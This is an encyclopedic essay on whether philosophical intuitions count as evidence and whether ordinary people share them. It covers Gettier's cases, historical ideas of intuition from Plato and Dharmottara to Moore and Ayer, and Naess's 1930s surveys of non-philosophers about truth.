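# Philosophical intuitions as evidence: the history of the idea and whether ordinary people share it

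## What philosophers mean by an intuition

In analytic philosophy, an intuition is a state in which a claim seems true to someone who has not consciously reasoned their way to it. Philosophers often test a theory, such as a theory of knowledge or right action, by asking what seems true of an imagined situation, and many count the answer as evidence for or against the theory. Since the early 2000s, they have argued about whether people outside philosophy react to such situations in the same way. Some have also denied that philosophy relies on intuitions at all.

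The classic example is a story that Gettier (1963) used in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* against a familiar theory of knowledge. According to this theory, a person knows something exactly when it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is "justified", meaning that the person has good enough grounds for it. Gettier found versions of the theory in his prominent contemporaries Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and thought Plato might have accepted one too.

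In Gettier's example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true, but he inferred it from a false belief. Does Smith's conclusion count as knowledge?

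Gettier thought it clear that Smith does not know. But Smith's conclusion is true, and he believes it. He also has good grounds for it, given two assumptions that Gettier states at the outset: a person can have good grounds for a false belief, and someone who has good grounds for a belief also has good grounds for whatever they correctly deduce from it. Smith therefore meets all three of the theory's conditions, and the theory implies that he knows. Anyone who agrees that he does not know has to give up the theory or one of the two assumptions.

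The argument is more rigorous than it may look. Let GC(x, p) mean that a person x is related to a claim p as Smith is to the claim about the coins. Let JTB(x, p) mean that x has a justified true belief that p, and let K(x, p) mean that x knows that p. The diamond means "possibly" and the box means "necessarily".

1. ◇∃x∃p GC(x, p). Someone could be in Smith's position.
2. □∀x∀p (GC(x, p) → (JTB(x, p) ∧ ¬K(x, p))). Necessarily, anyone in that position has a justified true belief and lacks knowledge.
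3. Therefore ◇∃x∃p (JTB(x, p) ∧ ¬K(x, p)). Someone could have a justified true belief and lack knowledge.

Line 3 contradicts the theory that knowledge and justified true belief occur together in every possible situation. Because the theory covers possible situations as well as actual ones, an invented story like the one about Jones's coins can serve as a counterexample.

Line 2 states the verdict, but it is false as written because Gettier's text leaves a great deal out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* credits this objection to Timothy Williamson. Suppose that the company hires only people with ten coins in their pocket, and that Smith has read the rule. Nothing in the story excludes this, and with that extra evidence Smith plausibly does know. Williamson therefore weakens line 2 to say that if someone were in the position Gettier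 describes, that person would have a justified true belief without knowledge. But the truth of this premise depends on what the world happens to be like, and one real person in Smith's position who had read such a rule could make it false. Anna-Sara Malmgren proposes a still weaker premise, that it is possible to be in Smith's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. Line 3 follows directly from this. Critics reply that somebody could reject the usual verdict on Gettier's story and still accept Malmgren's premise, so the premise can hardly be what the verdict means.

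All these versions count against the theory. The dispute shows how much detail readers add when they judge a short story, so two people who give different answers about Smith may have imagined his situation differently.

Gettier's argument uses the method of cases, which tests a philosophical theory against verdicts on real or imagined situations. In a summary of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Machery defines a case as a description of an actual or possible situation. Some details of a case can change without affecting the argument. Gettier's coins could be buttons and the job a prize, as long as someone still ends up with a justified belief that is true by luck. Philosophers have written many such variants, known as Gettier cases. Machery also distinguishes testing a claim about knowledge itself from testing a claim about the concept of knowledge or the meaning of the word. This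 distinction affects whether ordinary people's judgments are relevant. Their use of a concept they share is part of the subject matter of a theory about that concept, but if the theory is about knowledge itself, someone has to explain why their opinions, or those of philosophers, should count.

Moral philosophers use the method too. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, asks the reader to imagine being a surgeon whose transplants always succeed. Five patients will die today without new organs. A healthy young man who has come in for his yearly check-up has the right blood type and could supply all the organs they need. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he refuses. May the surgeon cut him up anyway? Thomson reports that everybody she had asked said no.

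That verdict counts against act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right exactly when it produces the most well-being, since the operation would kill one person but save five. Thomson herself compared the case with one in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer away from five workmen and into one. Everybody she had asked said that the driver may do so, and she looked for a principle that would explain the difference between the two verdicts. So a verdict can be used as a counterexample to a theory, or as one of several data that a good theory should explain.

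Other intuitions don't require a story, such as the intuition that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. This seems true to most people as soon as they understand it, without their having to check coloured objects first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) includes this example. Another is the principle that a heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain. Applied repeatedly, this principle implies that a single grain is a heap. Most people who follow the argument decide that something has gone wrong, and may well blame the principle, but it still seems true to them, much as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Examples like this are the main reason for distinguishing intuitions from beliefs, though philosophers disagree about whether an intuition is a kind of belief, an inclination to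 believe, or a separate kind of mental state.

### The state and the claim

The word "intuition" is ambiguous, which causes a good deal of confusion. It can refer to a mental event, such as when it seems to a reader that Smith does not know, or to what seems true in that event, that Smith does not know. The event is usually called the "intuiting" and the claim the "intuited". An intuiting happens in one person at a particular time, whereas the claim is about Smith and not about anyone's reaction to him.

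If the evidence is the intuiting rather than what is intuited, the argument against the theory of knowledge has an extra step at the beginning: it seems to me that Smith does not know, so he probably does not know, so the theory is false. The extra step goes from a fact about a mind to a fact about knowledge, and it is fair to ask what justifies it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux press this point in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*. They argue that it is hard to see how looking into one's own mind could provide evidence about abstract things, or about what would have happened in situations that never arose. One could reply that philosophers were only ever studying their own concepts, but Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think this poorly describes what many philosophers take themselves to be doing.

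If the evidence is instead the claim intuited, the argument starts from the premise that Smith lacks knowledge and doesn't mention anyone's intuition. This fits the way philosophers write. Gettier never uses the word "intuition" in his paper, and his premises are about Smith, Jones and the coins in their pockets. This view also seems to protect the argument from surveys, because a survey of what people think about the case can't contradict a claim about Smith.

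But anyone who offers Smith's ignorance as evidence can expect to be asked how they know about it, and if they can only answer that it seems so, they are relying on the intuiting again. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intuition settles on the view that having the intuition gives a person some reason to accept the claim, which further considerations can outweigh, and that the claim then serves as a premise against the theory. Similarly, a jury may convict a driver because the light was red, but if it has only a witness's word for that, the witness's eyesight matters.

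*Is it right to use intuition as evidence?* (2019), a short essay from Oxford University Press, argues that philosophers who rely on how things seem to them owe some account of whether such seemings are a reliable guide. They also have to take seriously the suggestion that culture, evolution or the order in which they met the cases has shaped those seemings. That is right, but the obligation also applies to philosophers who don't count seemings as evidence. Machery holds that the facts about a case, rather than people's judgments about those facts, are the evidence that bears on a theory, but he still thinks the method of cases is indefensible. These views are consistent, because even if the evidence is a fact about Smith, a philosopher has to be able to tell what the fact is, and widespread disagreement among competent judges would be some reason to doubt that anyone can.

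### Four questions about other people

Suppose somebody says that ordinary people share philosophers' intuitions. That could mean any of four things:

- They use the word "intuition" as philosophers use it.
- They have the same mental state, whatever they call it.
- They treat that state as evidence, so that the way a case strikes them gives them a reason to accept a claim about it.
- They reach the same verdicts, for example that Smith does not know.

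Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. Suppose Ana and Ben have just heard about Smith and the coins, and both say that Smith's belief isn't knowledge. Asked why, Ana says that Smith counted the wrong man's coins, so he was right only by luck. Ben thinks for a while and says that he can't explain it, but it just doesn't seem like knowledge to him.

Their verdicts agree, and a questionnaire with two boxes to tick would record them as identical. Ben has described something close to what philosophers call an intuition, without using the word. About Ana it is harder to say. She may have reasoned her way to the verdict, in which case it was not an intuition in the philosophers' sense, or it may have struck her at once and the reason may have come afterwards. They may also differ over evidence. Should a friend insist that Smith does know, Ana will point to the coins.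 Ben can only repeat how the case strikes him, and he might think that this counts for something, or he might shrug and say that it is only his reaction. Nothing he has told us so far decides which. (Gettier, incidentally, resembles Ana at least as much as Ben. Having called it clear that Smith does not know, he adds that Smith based his belief on a count of the coins in Jones's pocket, while the coins that made it true were in his own.)

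Two people can also have the same intuitions and give different verdicts. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, describes a town with a rule against making music at home after midnight within fifty feet of another person. A woman comes back to her apartment late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. Knobe reports feeling at once that she had broken the rule and that she had not. If most people react this way, two of them may share both intuitions and still give different answers, because each has to choose one. Knobe proposes this only for questions on which philosophers have long been divided, and calls the evidence for it indirect and inconclusive. Even so, it shows why a choice between two answers is a poor guide to the intuitions of the person who made it.

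Machery argues that people's judgments about philosophical cases are of the same kind as those they make when they read a newspaper or a novel. Some are quick and some are slow, and no special feeling is common to them all. On this view, ordinary people have intuitions, since an intuition is only a judgment. Other philosophers believe that an intuition is a distinctive conscious experience. If they are right, researchers would need more than a record of ordinary people's verdicts to find out whether they have intuitions.

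In *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) describe the field as using questionnaires, collections of text and other systematic observation to check the factual claims that philosophers make or assume when they build theories. The field's surveys typically give people without philosophical training a short story and ask for a judgment about it, so they mostly test whether those people reach the same verdicts as philosophers.

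Some philosophers have objected that such surveys collect answers and not genuine intuitions. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, replies that people can rarely tell from the inside whether an answer of theirs comes from a genuine intuition, and that there is no reason to think philosophers can tell any better in their own case. This reply works against anyone who wants to dismiss the surveys and keep relying on their own intuitions. It does not show that a survey of verdicts measures mental states, let alone that it is evidence about what ordinary people treat as a reason.

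## Intuition and judgments about cases before 1900

Before 1900, philosophers who tested a theory against a story hardly ever called their verdict an intuition. When philosophers wrote about intuition, they mostly had in mind very simple truths, such as those of arithmetic, or a person's awareness of their own mind. The English moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick came closest to connecting the term with the practice of arguing from cases, in 1874.

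### What the word meant

René Descartes discusses intuition in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he began in 1619 and never finished. In Rule 3 he recognises two ways of gaining knowledge without fear of error, intuition and deduction. Paul (2022) explains in *Cartesian intuition* that intuition is a kind of perception by the intellect, not the senses. Descartes gives four examples of what a person can intuit, namely that he exists, that he is thinking, that just three lines bound a triangle, and that a single surface bounds a sphere. In each case the person has to grasp the whole claim at once.

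Deduction takes longer than intuition. Someone can work out how A is related to B, B to C, C to D and D to E without seeing how A is related to E. Descartes's remedy was to run through the chain repeatedly, until he hardly relied on memory and seemed to see the whole at once. Gaukroger, in *Descartes's Conception of Inference*, therefore describes deduction as modelled on intuition.

Descartes trusted intuitions because they are "clear and distinct". On Paul's reading, a perception is clear when it presents its content to a person as true, and distinct when it is completely clear. Such a perception compels assent and cannot be false. Paul also points out that Descartes separated the perception from the act of assenting to it. Many present-day philosophers similarly describe an intuition as an intellectual seeming, a conscious state in which a claim appears true whether or not the person believes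 it. But they don't claim that intuitions are certain. Gettier's verdict on Smith would fail Descartes's test, because a reader can understand the story perfectly and still hesitate.

Descartes thought that everyone could have intuitions, but that people overlooked most of theirs because they disdained such simple matters. In Rule 3 he also tells readers to look for what they can intuit or deduce themselves, not for "what other people have thought". So he expected ordinary people to share the mental state, but would have seen no use in counting their opinions. His confidence that they shared it rested on his theory of innate ideas. Hintikka (1999), in *The emperor's new intuitions*, holds that every major classical philosopher based his appeals to intuition on some such theory.

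John Locke rejected innate ideas but accepted intuition as a source of knowledge. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he defines knowledge as the perception that two ideas agree or disagree. Knowledge is intuitive when the mind perceives this directly, as when it sees that white is not black or that three is more than two. Other knowledge needs intermediate steps. Nobody can see that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles just by comparing the two ideas, so a geometer brings in other angles that equal both. Each step of the proof must itself be intuitive, so for Locke the certainty of mathematics rests on intuition.

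Locke thought that intuition could not err, because both ideas are before the mind and nothing comes between them. But this security comes with a limit, since intuitive knowledge for Locke covers only relations between ideas, apart from one's own existence. Someone who saw directly that the idea of knowledge disagrees with the idea of Smith's situation would learn something about those two ideas, but not whether their idea of knowledge was the right one to have.

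Immanuel Kant's word *Anschauung*, which English translators render as "intuition", has yet another meaning. Symons, in *Intuition and Philosophical Methodology*, cites the passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787) in which Kant says that an intuition relates immediately to a particular thing. A concept relates to things indirectly, through features that many of them can share. When I look at the cup on my desk, intuition presents this one object and the concept "cup" classifies it. Only the two together produce a judgment, so a Kantian intuition is neither true nor false by itself. A verdict about whether Smith knows something already applies the concept of knowledge, so it could not be a Kantian intuition.

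Kant also believed in a "pure" intuition of space and time, on which mathematicians rely. A geometer who wants to prove something about all triangles constructs one, on paper or in imagination, and works out from it what must be true of any other. Kant thought one triangle could be a guide to the rest because space and time are the forms in which human beings perceive anything, so whatever is true of space is true of every object we could perceive. He didn't extend this claim to things as they are apart from our perception, because that would take an intellectual intuition, which he denied that human beings have.

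The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, Kant's contemporary, preferred to speak of common sense. He meant principles that everybody relies on and nobody can prove, such as that what we distinctly remember really happened, or that what we distinctly perceive exists. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid says that people believe such a principle as soon as they understand it, without weighing arguments, and he calls judgments of this kind intuitive. He trusted them because they come from the constitution of the human mind, and because anyone trying to prove that our faculties are reliable would have to use those same faculties.

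Reid's position, unlike Descartes's, implies that if common sense belongs to human nature, people everywhere should have it. Reid accepted their agreement as evidence. On questions that any sane adult can judge, he gave great authority to agreement across ages and nations, among both the learned and the unlearned, unless someone could identify an equally universal prejudice that explained it. He also looked for this agreement in language. He thought that all languages distinguish acting from being acted upon, so all peoples must draw the distinction. His case therefore depended partly on factual claims about what ordinary people think. He supported these claims with the languages and histories that an educated Scot of his time could know about, which provided some evidence but much less than the claims required.

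In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick distinguished three kinds of ethical intuitionism according to what people claim to intuit. "Perceptional" intuitionists claim that conscience directly sees whether a particular act is right or wrong. "Dogmatic" intuitionists start from the general rules of everyday morality, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. "Philosophical" intuitionists look for a few more abstract principles that explain those rules and correct them where necessary. One principle Sidgwick proposed was that, from an impartial point of view, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's.

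Sidgwick's use of the word "intuition" is close to the modern one. When he called a judgment intuitive, he meant that its truth seemed to be known immediately and not through reasoning, and he left open whether it really was true. He trusted an apparent intuition only if its terms were clear, it survived careful reflection, and it was consistent with whatever else seemed self-evident. He also thought that if someone else denies what seems obvious to me, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in their mind than in mine, I should remain neutral for the time being.

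Sidgwick doubted that judgments about particular acts were reliable. He observed that one person can judge the same conduct differently at different times without learning anything new about it, and that people who seem equally competent often disagree. He said that such conflicts lead people to look for general rules. More than a century later, experimental philosophers measured both kinds of variation.

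### Arguments from cases

Stich and Tobia write in *Intuition and Its Critics* that philosophers have judged hypothetical situations since antiquity, with an answer coming to mind almost immediately and without conscious reasoning. Alvin Goldman, quoted in Ashton and Mizrahi's *Intuition Talk is Not Methodologically Cheap*, also holds that earlier philosophers argued this way but didn't call it "intuition". The word was, however, in use in philosophy journals by the 1860s. It is easy to show that old philosophical texts contain cases, but much harder to establish whether the verdicts in them came to mind immediately and without conscious reasoning, as Stich and Tobia describe.

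A famous judgment about a case comes near the beginning of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Cephalus, a wealthy old man, describes the comfort of having told the truth and paid one's debts, and Socrates asks whether justice is simply doing these things. He imagines a friend who leaves his weapons with you while sane, then goes mad and asks for them back. Socrates says everyone would agree that you shouldn't return them and that it wouldn't be just to do so. Cephalus agrees, and Socrates concludes that telling the truth and returning what one has received is not the definition of justice.

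This is the method of cases in much the form that Thomson used for the surgeon. Socrates offers no argument for the verdict. Cephalus's son Polemarchus, who takes over the discussion, doesn't dispute it either. To defend the saying that justice is giving people what one owes them, he reinterprets it so that friends owe each other good and not harm.

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, the young mathematician Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is true judgement. Socrates replies with the case of jurors who hear about a robbery or an assault that only an eyewitness could know about. Skilled speakers persuade them in the short time allowed by the court's water clock. If the jurors are justly persuaded and decide correctly on hearsay, they have judged truly but without knowledge. Socrates argues that this could not happen if the two were the same.

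Socrates gives reasons for his judgment that the jurors lack knowledge, but the reasons don't fit together very well. If the trial is just too short to teach the jurors what happened, a longer one might give them knowledge, but no trial could do so if only an eyewitness can know. A reader might accept the judgment for either reason, or reject it because people learn about past events from others all the time. An Athenian coming home from court could well have told his family that he knew who did it. So the argument depends on a view about what testimony can achieve, and agreement with Socrates may show only that someone shares that view.

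In the eighth century, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described beliefs that are correct by accident. The encyclopedia article *Gettier problem* relates two cases from his commentary on the *Ascertainment of Knowledge*, by the earlier Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti. In the first, someone lights a fire to roast meat, and the smell attracts a cloud of insects before any smoke rises. A distant observer mistakes the insects for smoke and concludes that there is a fire. In the second, a thirsty traveller in a desert mistakes a mirage for water, but when he reaches the spot he finds water hidden under a rock. Dharmottara held that neither the observer nor the traveller had knowledge. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Knowledge* credits the mirage case to Dharmakīrti himself.

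Dharmottara's verdicts on these cases may have been intuitions that guided his theory of knowledge, or the theory may have produced them. *On cognitions that are not episodes of knowledge*, a chapter on Tibetan theories of mind, quotes his statement, from a commentary on the same work, that to be knowledge is to cause a person to obtain the object. Read loosely, this would make the traveller's belief knowledge, because he acts on it and gets water, but read strictly it would not, because the water under the rock isn't the water he thought he saw. Dharmottara seems to have favoured the strict reading. In a related example, a man sees the light of a jewel shining through a keyhole, takes the light for the jewel, and finds the real jewel inside the room. Dharmottara commented that the jewel the man finds is not the one he took to be at the keyhole.

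Tibetan scholars who took over Dharmottara's work continued to deny that such beliefs are knowledge, but disagreed about what they are. A modern survey that asked only whether the observer knows about the fire would not have detected this disagreement. According to the same chapter, the translator rNgog Lo (1059–1109) put correct beliefs that lack proper evidence in a separate category, whose name modern scholars translate as "factive assessment". It included beliefs held for no reason, for a mistaken reason, or for a good reason that the person had not established. rNgog Lo reported that Dharmottara himself had treated them as a form of doubt. Sa paṇ, a later critic of the new category, also classed them as doubt, arguing that they settle nothing. The twelfth-century philosopher Phya pa thought they were more like inference, except that the evidence was missing.

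Philosophers of the Nyāya school, Buddhism's main rival in Indian logic, did change their verdict. Das (2021), in *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck*, examines a case much like Dharmottara's: someone mistakes mist on a hill for smoke, infers that there is a fire, and happens to be right. Early Nyāya philosophers held that knowledge must come from a source that could not have led to error. This person's source could have, so by their principles the person does not come to know about the fire. But they also defined a "knowledge-event", the conscious event of learning something, as any true awareness that is not a memory. The twelfth-century critic Śrīharṣa pointed out that lucky inferences meet this definition. In the fourteenth century Gaṅgeśa accepted the consequence, holding that an awareness that is not a memory is a knowledge-event if it attributes to a thing a property that the thing has. The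 hill does have a fire on it, so the person's conclusion counts as a knowledge-event.

Gaṅgeśa was classifying events of learning, whereas Gettier was writing about a condition a person can be in even while asleep, so Gaṅgeśa's answer should not be reported as a fourteenth-century Indian disagreement with Gettier. Gaṅgeśa also reached his answer by applying a definition and defending it against objections. The intuition that Das says is hard to shake off, that such a judgment could easily have been wrong, is a modern reader's. Scholars also sometimes disagree about what the old verdicts were. Das discusses a hidden parrot that strings words together at random and happens to say, in a friend's voice, that there is a pot in the next room. Two earlier interpreters thought Gaṅgeśa denied knowledge to a listener who believes it, but Das finds little support for this in the text.

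Peter of Mantua, a fourteenth-century Italian logician, gives a shorter example. Plato is running in front of you, and you mistake him for Socrates, so you firmly believe that Socrates is running. Socrates is in fact running, but in Rome, and you have no idea of this. Your belief is true, but you don't know that Socrates is running. Hilpinen (2016) translates the passage in *Peirce, perfect knowledge, and the Gettier problem* and compares it with Gettier's cases.

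Peter's case resembles a Gettier case partly because of how Hilpinen presents it. Peter says that you believe firmly, but not that you have good grounds. Hilpinen suggests imagining that Plato is disguised to look like Socrates, which makes the mistake reasonable. Peter didn't need the disguise because he had a different target. In a later chapter, *Sed ubi Socrates currit?*, Hilpinen (2017) says that medieval philosophers aimed such objections at the commonly accepted view that knowledge is firmly held true belief. The case works against that view as Peter wrote it, but it becomes a Gettier case only once the reader adds the justification.

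Antognazza (2020) argues that hardly any major philosopher before the twentieth century thought about knowledge and belief in terms of justified true belief, and *More on knowledge before Gettier* (2024) names two other scholars who deny that this was the traditional conception. If they are right, earlier philosophers were not trying to refute the theory that Gettier attacked, and it is misleading to describe Dharmottara and Peter as having solved his problem early. They share a narrower observation with him. Philosophers in three traditions, at least two of which developed without knowledge of each other's cases, noticed that a person can be right by accident and refused to call that knowledge.

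### What the texts can show about other people

It is unclear how far this agreement extends beyond philosophers. These writers were all highly trained, and they wrote mainly for people who were trained or wanted to be. Socrates does say that everyone would refuse to return the weapons, but this is only what Plato expected, and Plato also wrote Cephalus's reply. Thomson made a similar claim when she reported that everybody she had asked condemned the surgeon, though hers was based on asking some people.

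Still, an expected reaction is some evidence. An author who wants to persuade readers has a motive to choose a verdict they will accept, and when he gives no argument for it, he must think they'll accept it without one. The weapon case is therefore weak evidence of what Plato's audience thought, though stronger than the jury case, where Socrates has to supply reasons. Xenophon, another follower of Socrates, uses a similar example, in which someone secretly takes a sword from a despondent friend who might kill himself. This makes it more likely that the verdict was widely accepted among educated Greeks. Cicero gives the same verdict on a deposited sword three centuries later, but he had read Plato, so his agreement is hardly independent.

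Copying of this sort is a serious problem for anyone counting historical verdicts. Hanke (2022) shows in *Epistemic Sophisms, Calculatores and John Mair's Circle* how logicians reused the same scenarios from the fourteenth century to the sixteenth. Twenty manuscripts about a running Socrates might preserve one person's judgment and nineteen copies of it.

Hanke's study raises another difficulty. The puzzles about knowledge that William Heytesbury made popular at Oxford in the 1330s, and that Peter of Mantua and others took up in Italy, were exercises in formal debate. One party laid down a scenario and the other had to respond to further statements consistently with it, so the question was what followed from the assumptions. For example, Jerome Pardo, who taught with the Scottish logician John Mair in Paris, asked around 1500 whether someone can know that Socrates is running while merely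 conjecturing that he knows it. Pardo thought it more probable that this is impossible. He may also have found this obvious, but he wrote down a derivation: conjecturing that you know something includes conjecturing that it is so, and nobody can know and merely conjecture the same thing.

Good evidence about ordinary people would record how a fair number of people without philosophical training answered the same question about the same story, and preferably how they explained their answers. It would also record how they responded to disagreement, to help show whether they treated their reactions as evidence. No such record is known for any of the cases described here. If Socrates or anyone else asked ordinary Athenians about the madman's weapons, their answers have not survived.

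Some sources from before 1900 offer partial evidence of how ordinary people judged cases. Athenian juries consisted of hundreds of ordinary citizens, and some of the speeches they heard survive. But the jurors voted in secret, gave no reasons, and were deciding real disputes after hours of advocacy. Locke argued that no moral rule is innate, citing travellers' reports of peoples who, for instance, exposed or buried their children without remorse. These reports concern ordinary people far from any university, but they are second-hand and sometimes sensational. They also describe what people did, which is an uncertain guide to what they would have said about a case described to them.

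Everyday language may be the most promising source of evidence about ordinary usage. Letters, plays and court testimony contain many claims to know something, and a historian could look for speakers who discovered that they had been right by luck and see whether they took back the word "know". This evidence would overrepresent people who could write or who ended up in court. Historians would also have to gather it separately for each language, since Greek, Latin and Sanskrit each have several words that English translators render as "knowledge". Even a large collection would mostly show what speakers judged, not whether they had anything like Descartes's clear perception.

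## Moore, his critics and ordinary language philosophy, 1900 to 1960

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore took the word "intuition" from Sidgwick and gave it a narrower meaning. In the preface to *Principia Ethica* (1903), he explains that he calls some ethical claims intuitions only because nobody can prove or disprove them. These were claims about what is good in itself, such as that the enjoyment of beautiful things is good. He excluded claims about which acts are right, because they depend partly on the acts' effects, which people can investigate. Moore used the word for the claims themselves, not for a special faculty or state of mind, and said he was implying nothing about how anyone comes to know them. He added that any way of recognising a truth can also lead someone to accept a falsehood.

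Moore also argued from cases. Sidgwick had held that beauty has no value apart from people's awareness of it. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and to suppose that nobody will ever see either. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, though on his own account he could not prove it. By 1912, when he published *Ethics*, he had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some form of consciousness, which conflicts with his earlier verdict.

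It is unclear whether Moore regarded his reaction to the two worlds as evidence, because two remarks in *Principia Ethica* are hard to reconcile. He wrote that a claim's appearing true is never a valid argument that it is true, but also that intuition can give someone a reason for holding a claim to be true. Perhaps he was separating what makes a claim true from what makes a person reasonable in believing it. He would still need to explain why it is reasonable to believe something because it appears true, and he said little about that.

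In *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925), Moore listed things he was certain he knew, such as that he had a body and that the earth had existed for many years before he was born. He added that very many other people knew the same sort of thing about themselves. If a philosopher's argument implied that there were no material objects, Moore would conclude that one of its premises was false, since he was surer of having a body than of any such premise. He didn't call the things on his list intuitions. He thought he must have had evidence for many of them, though he could no longer say what it was. According to Symons, philosophers didn't widely equate common sense with intuition until much later, although Bertrand Russell had already done so in a reply to the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

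Two Oxford philosophers applied the idea of self-evidence to duties, which Moore had refused to do. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that people recognise an obligation directly, as they recognise a mathematical truth. He advised anyone who doubted an obligation to get into the situation that gives rise to it, or imagine being in it, and then use their capacity for moral thinking. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed general duties that he considered self-evident, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, showing gratitude and not harming others. These duties can conflict, and Ross did not think it self-evident what a person ought to do in such cases.

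Ross used an example to challenge Moore's view that the right act is the one with the best results. Suppose that keeping a promise to one man would do him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good to someone else. Ross did not think it self-evident that one should break the promise. He was also unusually explicit about whose judgments count, writing that the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, as perceptions are the data of natural science. A survey of the general public would therefore include many people whose convictions Ross did not count as data.

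### Disagreement and an undefined word

The logical positivists held that a claim has factual content only if some possible observation would bear on it. A. J. Ayer, the most widely read of them in English, attacked moral intuition in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He said that one person may be intuitively certain of a claim that another finds doubtful or false. Without a way to decide between conflicting intuitions, he argued, "a mere appeal to intuition is worthless" as a test of whether a claim is true. He concluded that basic moral judgments express feelings and are neither true nor false.

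Ross could reply that he claimed his principles were evident only to people who were mature enough and had paid enough attention. But this reply works only if we can recognise maturity without checking who accepts the principles. Perception is partly similar, since people who disagree about how many chairs are in a room settle it by looking again. But a fresh count can surprise both of them, while two people who consult their intuitions again will usually give the same answers as before. How serious this problem is depends on how often people really disagree. Ayer called the disagreement notorious but said no more about it.

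Herbert Feigl, once a member of the Vienna Circle, Moritz Schlick's group of positivists, doubted that even agreement on an intuition would support it. Lutz (2009), in *Ideal Language Philosophy and Experiments on Intuitions*, describes a 1958 paper in which Feigl distinguished seven senses of "intuition". Feigl had no objection to hunches, in which people unknowingly apply what they have learned from experience, since anyone can check whether a hunch was right. He objected to intuitions about matters that no observation could test. Psychologists might be able to explain why many people share such an intuition without assuming that it is true. Reid had treated widespread agreement as evidence unless someone could identify a common prejudice behind it, and Feigl was in effect proposing to look for such a prejudice.

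Others complained that philosophers hadn't explained their methods or their terms. Preston (2015), in *Intuition in Analytic Philosophy*, cites Susan Stebbing, R. G. Collingwood and Ernest Nagel, who pointed out in the 1930s that analytic philosophers had left basic questions about their supposedly shared method unanswered or had answered them differently. Collingwood objected that analysts took their starting points from science and common sense and never defended the principles by which they then proceeded. In 1946 Leslie Belton, a master's student in Sheffield, wrote a dissertation on "intuition". Andow (2015), in *How “Intuition” Exploded*, quotes Belton's opinion that no word in common use among philosophers needed an accepted definition more urgently.

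Andow also quotes the philosopher L. J. Cohen, who dated the modern sense of the word, an immediate judgment that the person has not inferred from anything, to about the time Belton was asking for a definition. Cohen wrote in 1986 that this sense "began to prevail in the later 1940s", and that it then became fairly common for philosophers to invoke intuitions explicitly, at least in North America.

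### Naess's interviews about truth

In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess asked people without philosophical training what they thought, which neither Moore nor Ayer had tried. He had attended the Vienna Circle's seminars from 1934. Murphy (2014), in *Experimental Philosophy, 1935–1965*, reports that Naess was puzzled to hear philosophers who prided themselves on a scientific attitude rely on intuition when they discussed how people use words. Books on truth were full of remarks about what "the man in the street" or "common sense" takes truth to be, and Naess wanted to know how the writers had found this out. He wrote that some might have asked their wives or assistants, but he saw little sign of it.

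Arne Næss published his results in *"Truth" as Conceived by Those Who Are Not Professional Philosophers* (1938). He and his assistants had questioned 300 people, some of them still at school. They asked for examples of true things, a definition of "something is true", and above all the "common characteristic" of everything that is true. They also asked people to judge other people's definitions. Asay notes in *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth* that many of those interviewed could associate freely, and that the interviewers were themselves novices on the subject so that they would not steer the conversation.

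Ulatowski, in *Ordinary Truth in Tarski and Næss*, reproduces parts of two interviews. A 22-year-old medical student, asked what all true things have in common, mostly said nothing, though he did ask whether it mattered who told the truth. A 36-year-old barrister, who was studying literature, answered that what he had thought must agree with what is observed. He then began to criticise his own answer. He asked how anyone could establish that a thought and an observation agree, and suggested that the test would be very inexact, since other people also have to observe the thing and talk about it. Both men were educated, so Naess's "non-philosophers" should not be taken as a cross-section of Norwegians.

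About 94% of those questioned said that true things have something in common, but they disagreed widely about what it is. Their answers included what someone can prove, what the senses show, what everybody agrees on and what serves life. Murphy counts thirty-seven theories in Naess's material, while Naess later spoke of about thirteen interesting differences, so the total probably depends on how finely one sorts the answers. Only 7% accepted "agreement with reality" as an accurate account of truth, and 5% "agreement with fact", although philosophers had often presented something of the kind as the common-sense view. Naess concluded that it was "nonsensical to speak of *the* common sense view" of truth.

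He admitted some weaknesses in his method. To count the answers, he took them out of context and treated them as answers to one question, though he knew they weren't. His criterion for whether people had understood the questions, which he called "very superficial", was that they produced formulations much like those in philosophers' theories. Nearly everyone aged 13 or over met it. He answered critics who might demand "real" understanding by asking whether philosophers really understood the questions, and how one could tell.

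The logician Alfred Tarski took an interest in these results because he wanted his definition of truth to fit everyday usage. The definition had to imply, for each sentence of a language, a statement on the pattern of "'It is snowing' is true if and only if it is snowing". In 1944 Tarski wrote that questionnaires could settle whether his definition agreed with common sense, and cited Naess. He reported that in one group only 15% had accepted that "true" meant agreeing with reality, while 90% had accepted the statement about snow. Naess found a similar pattern in a study published in 1953. Of 126 people, 87% said that putting "It is true that" in front of "There is at least one copy of the Bible in the University Library" does not change what the sentence asserts.

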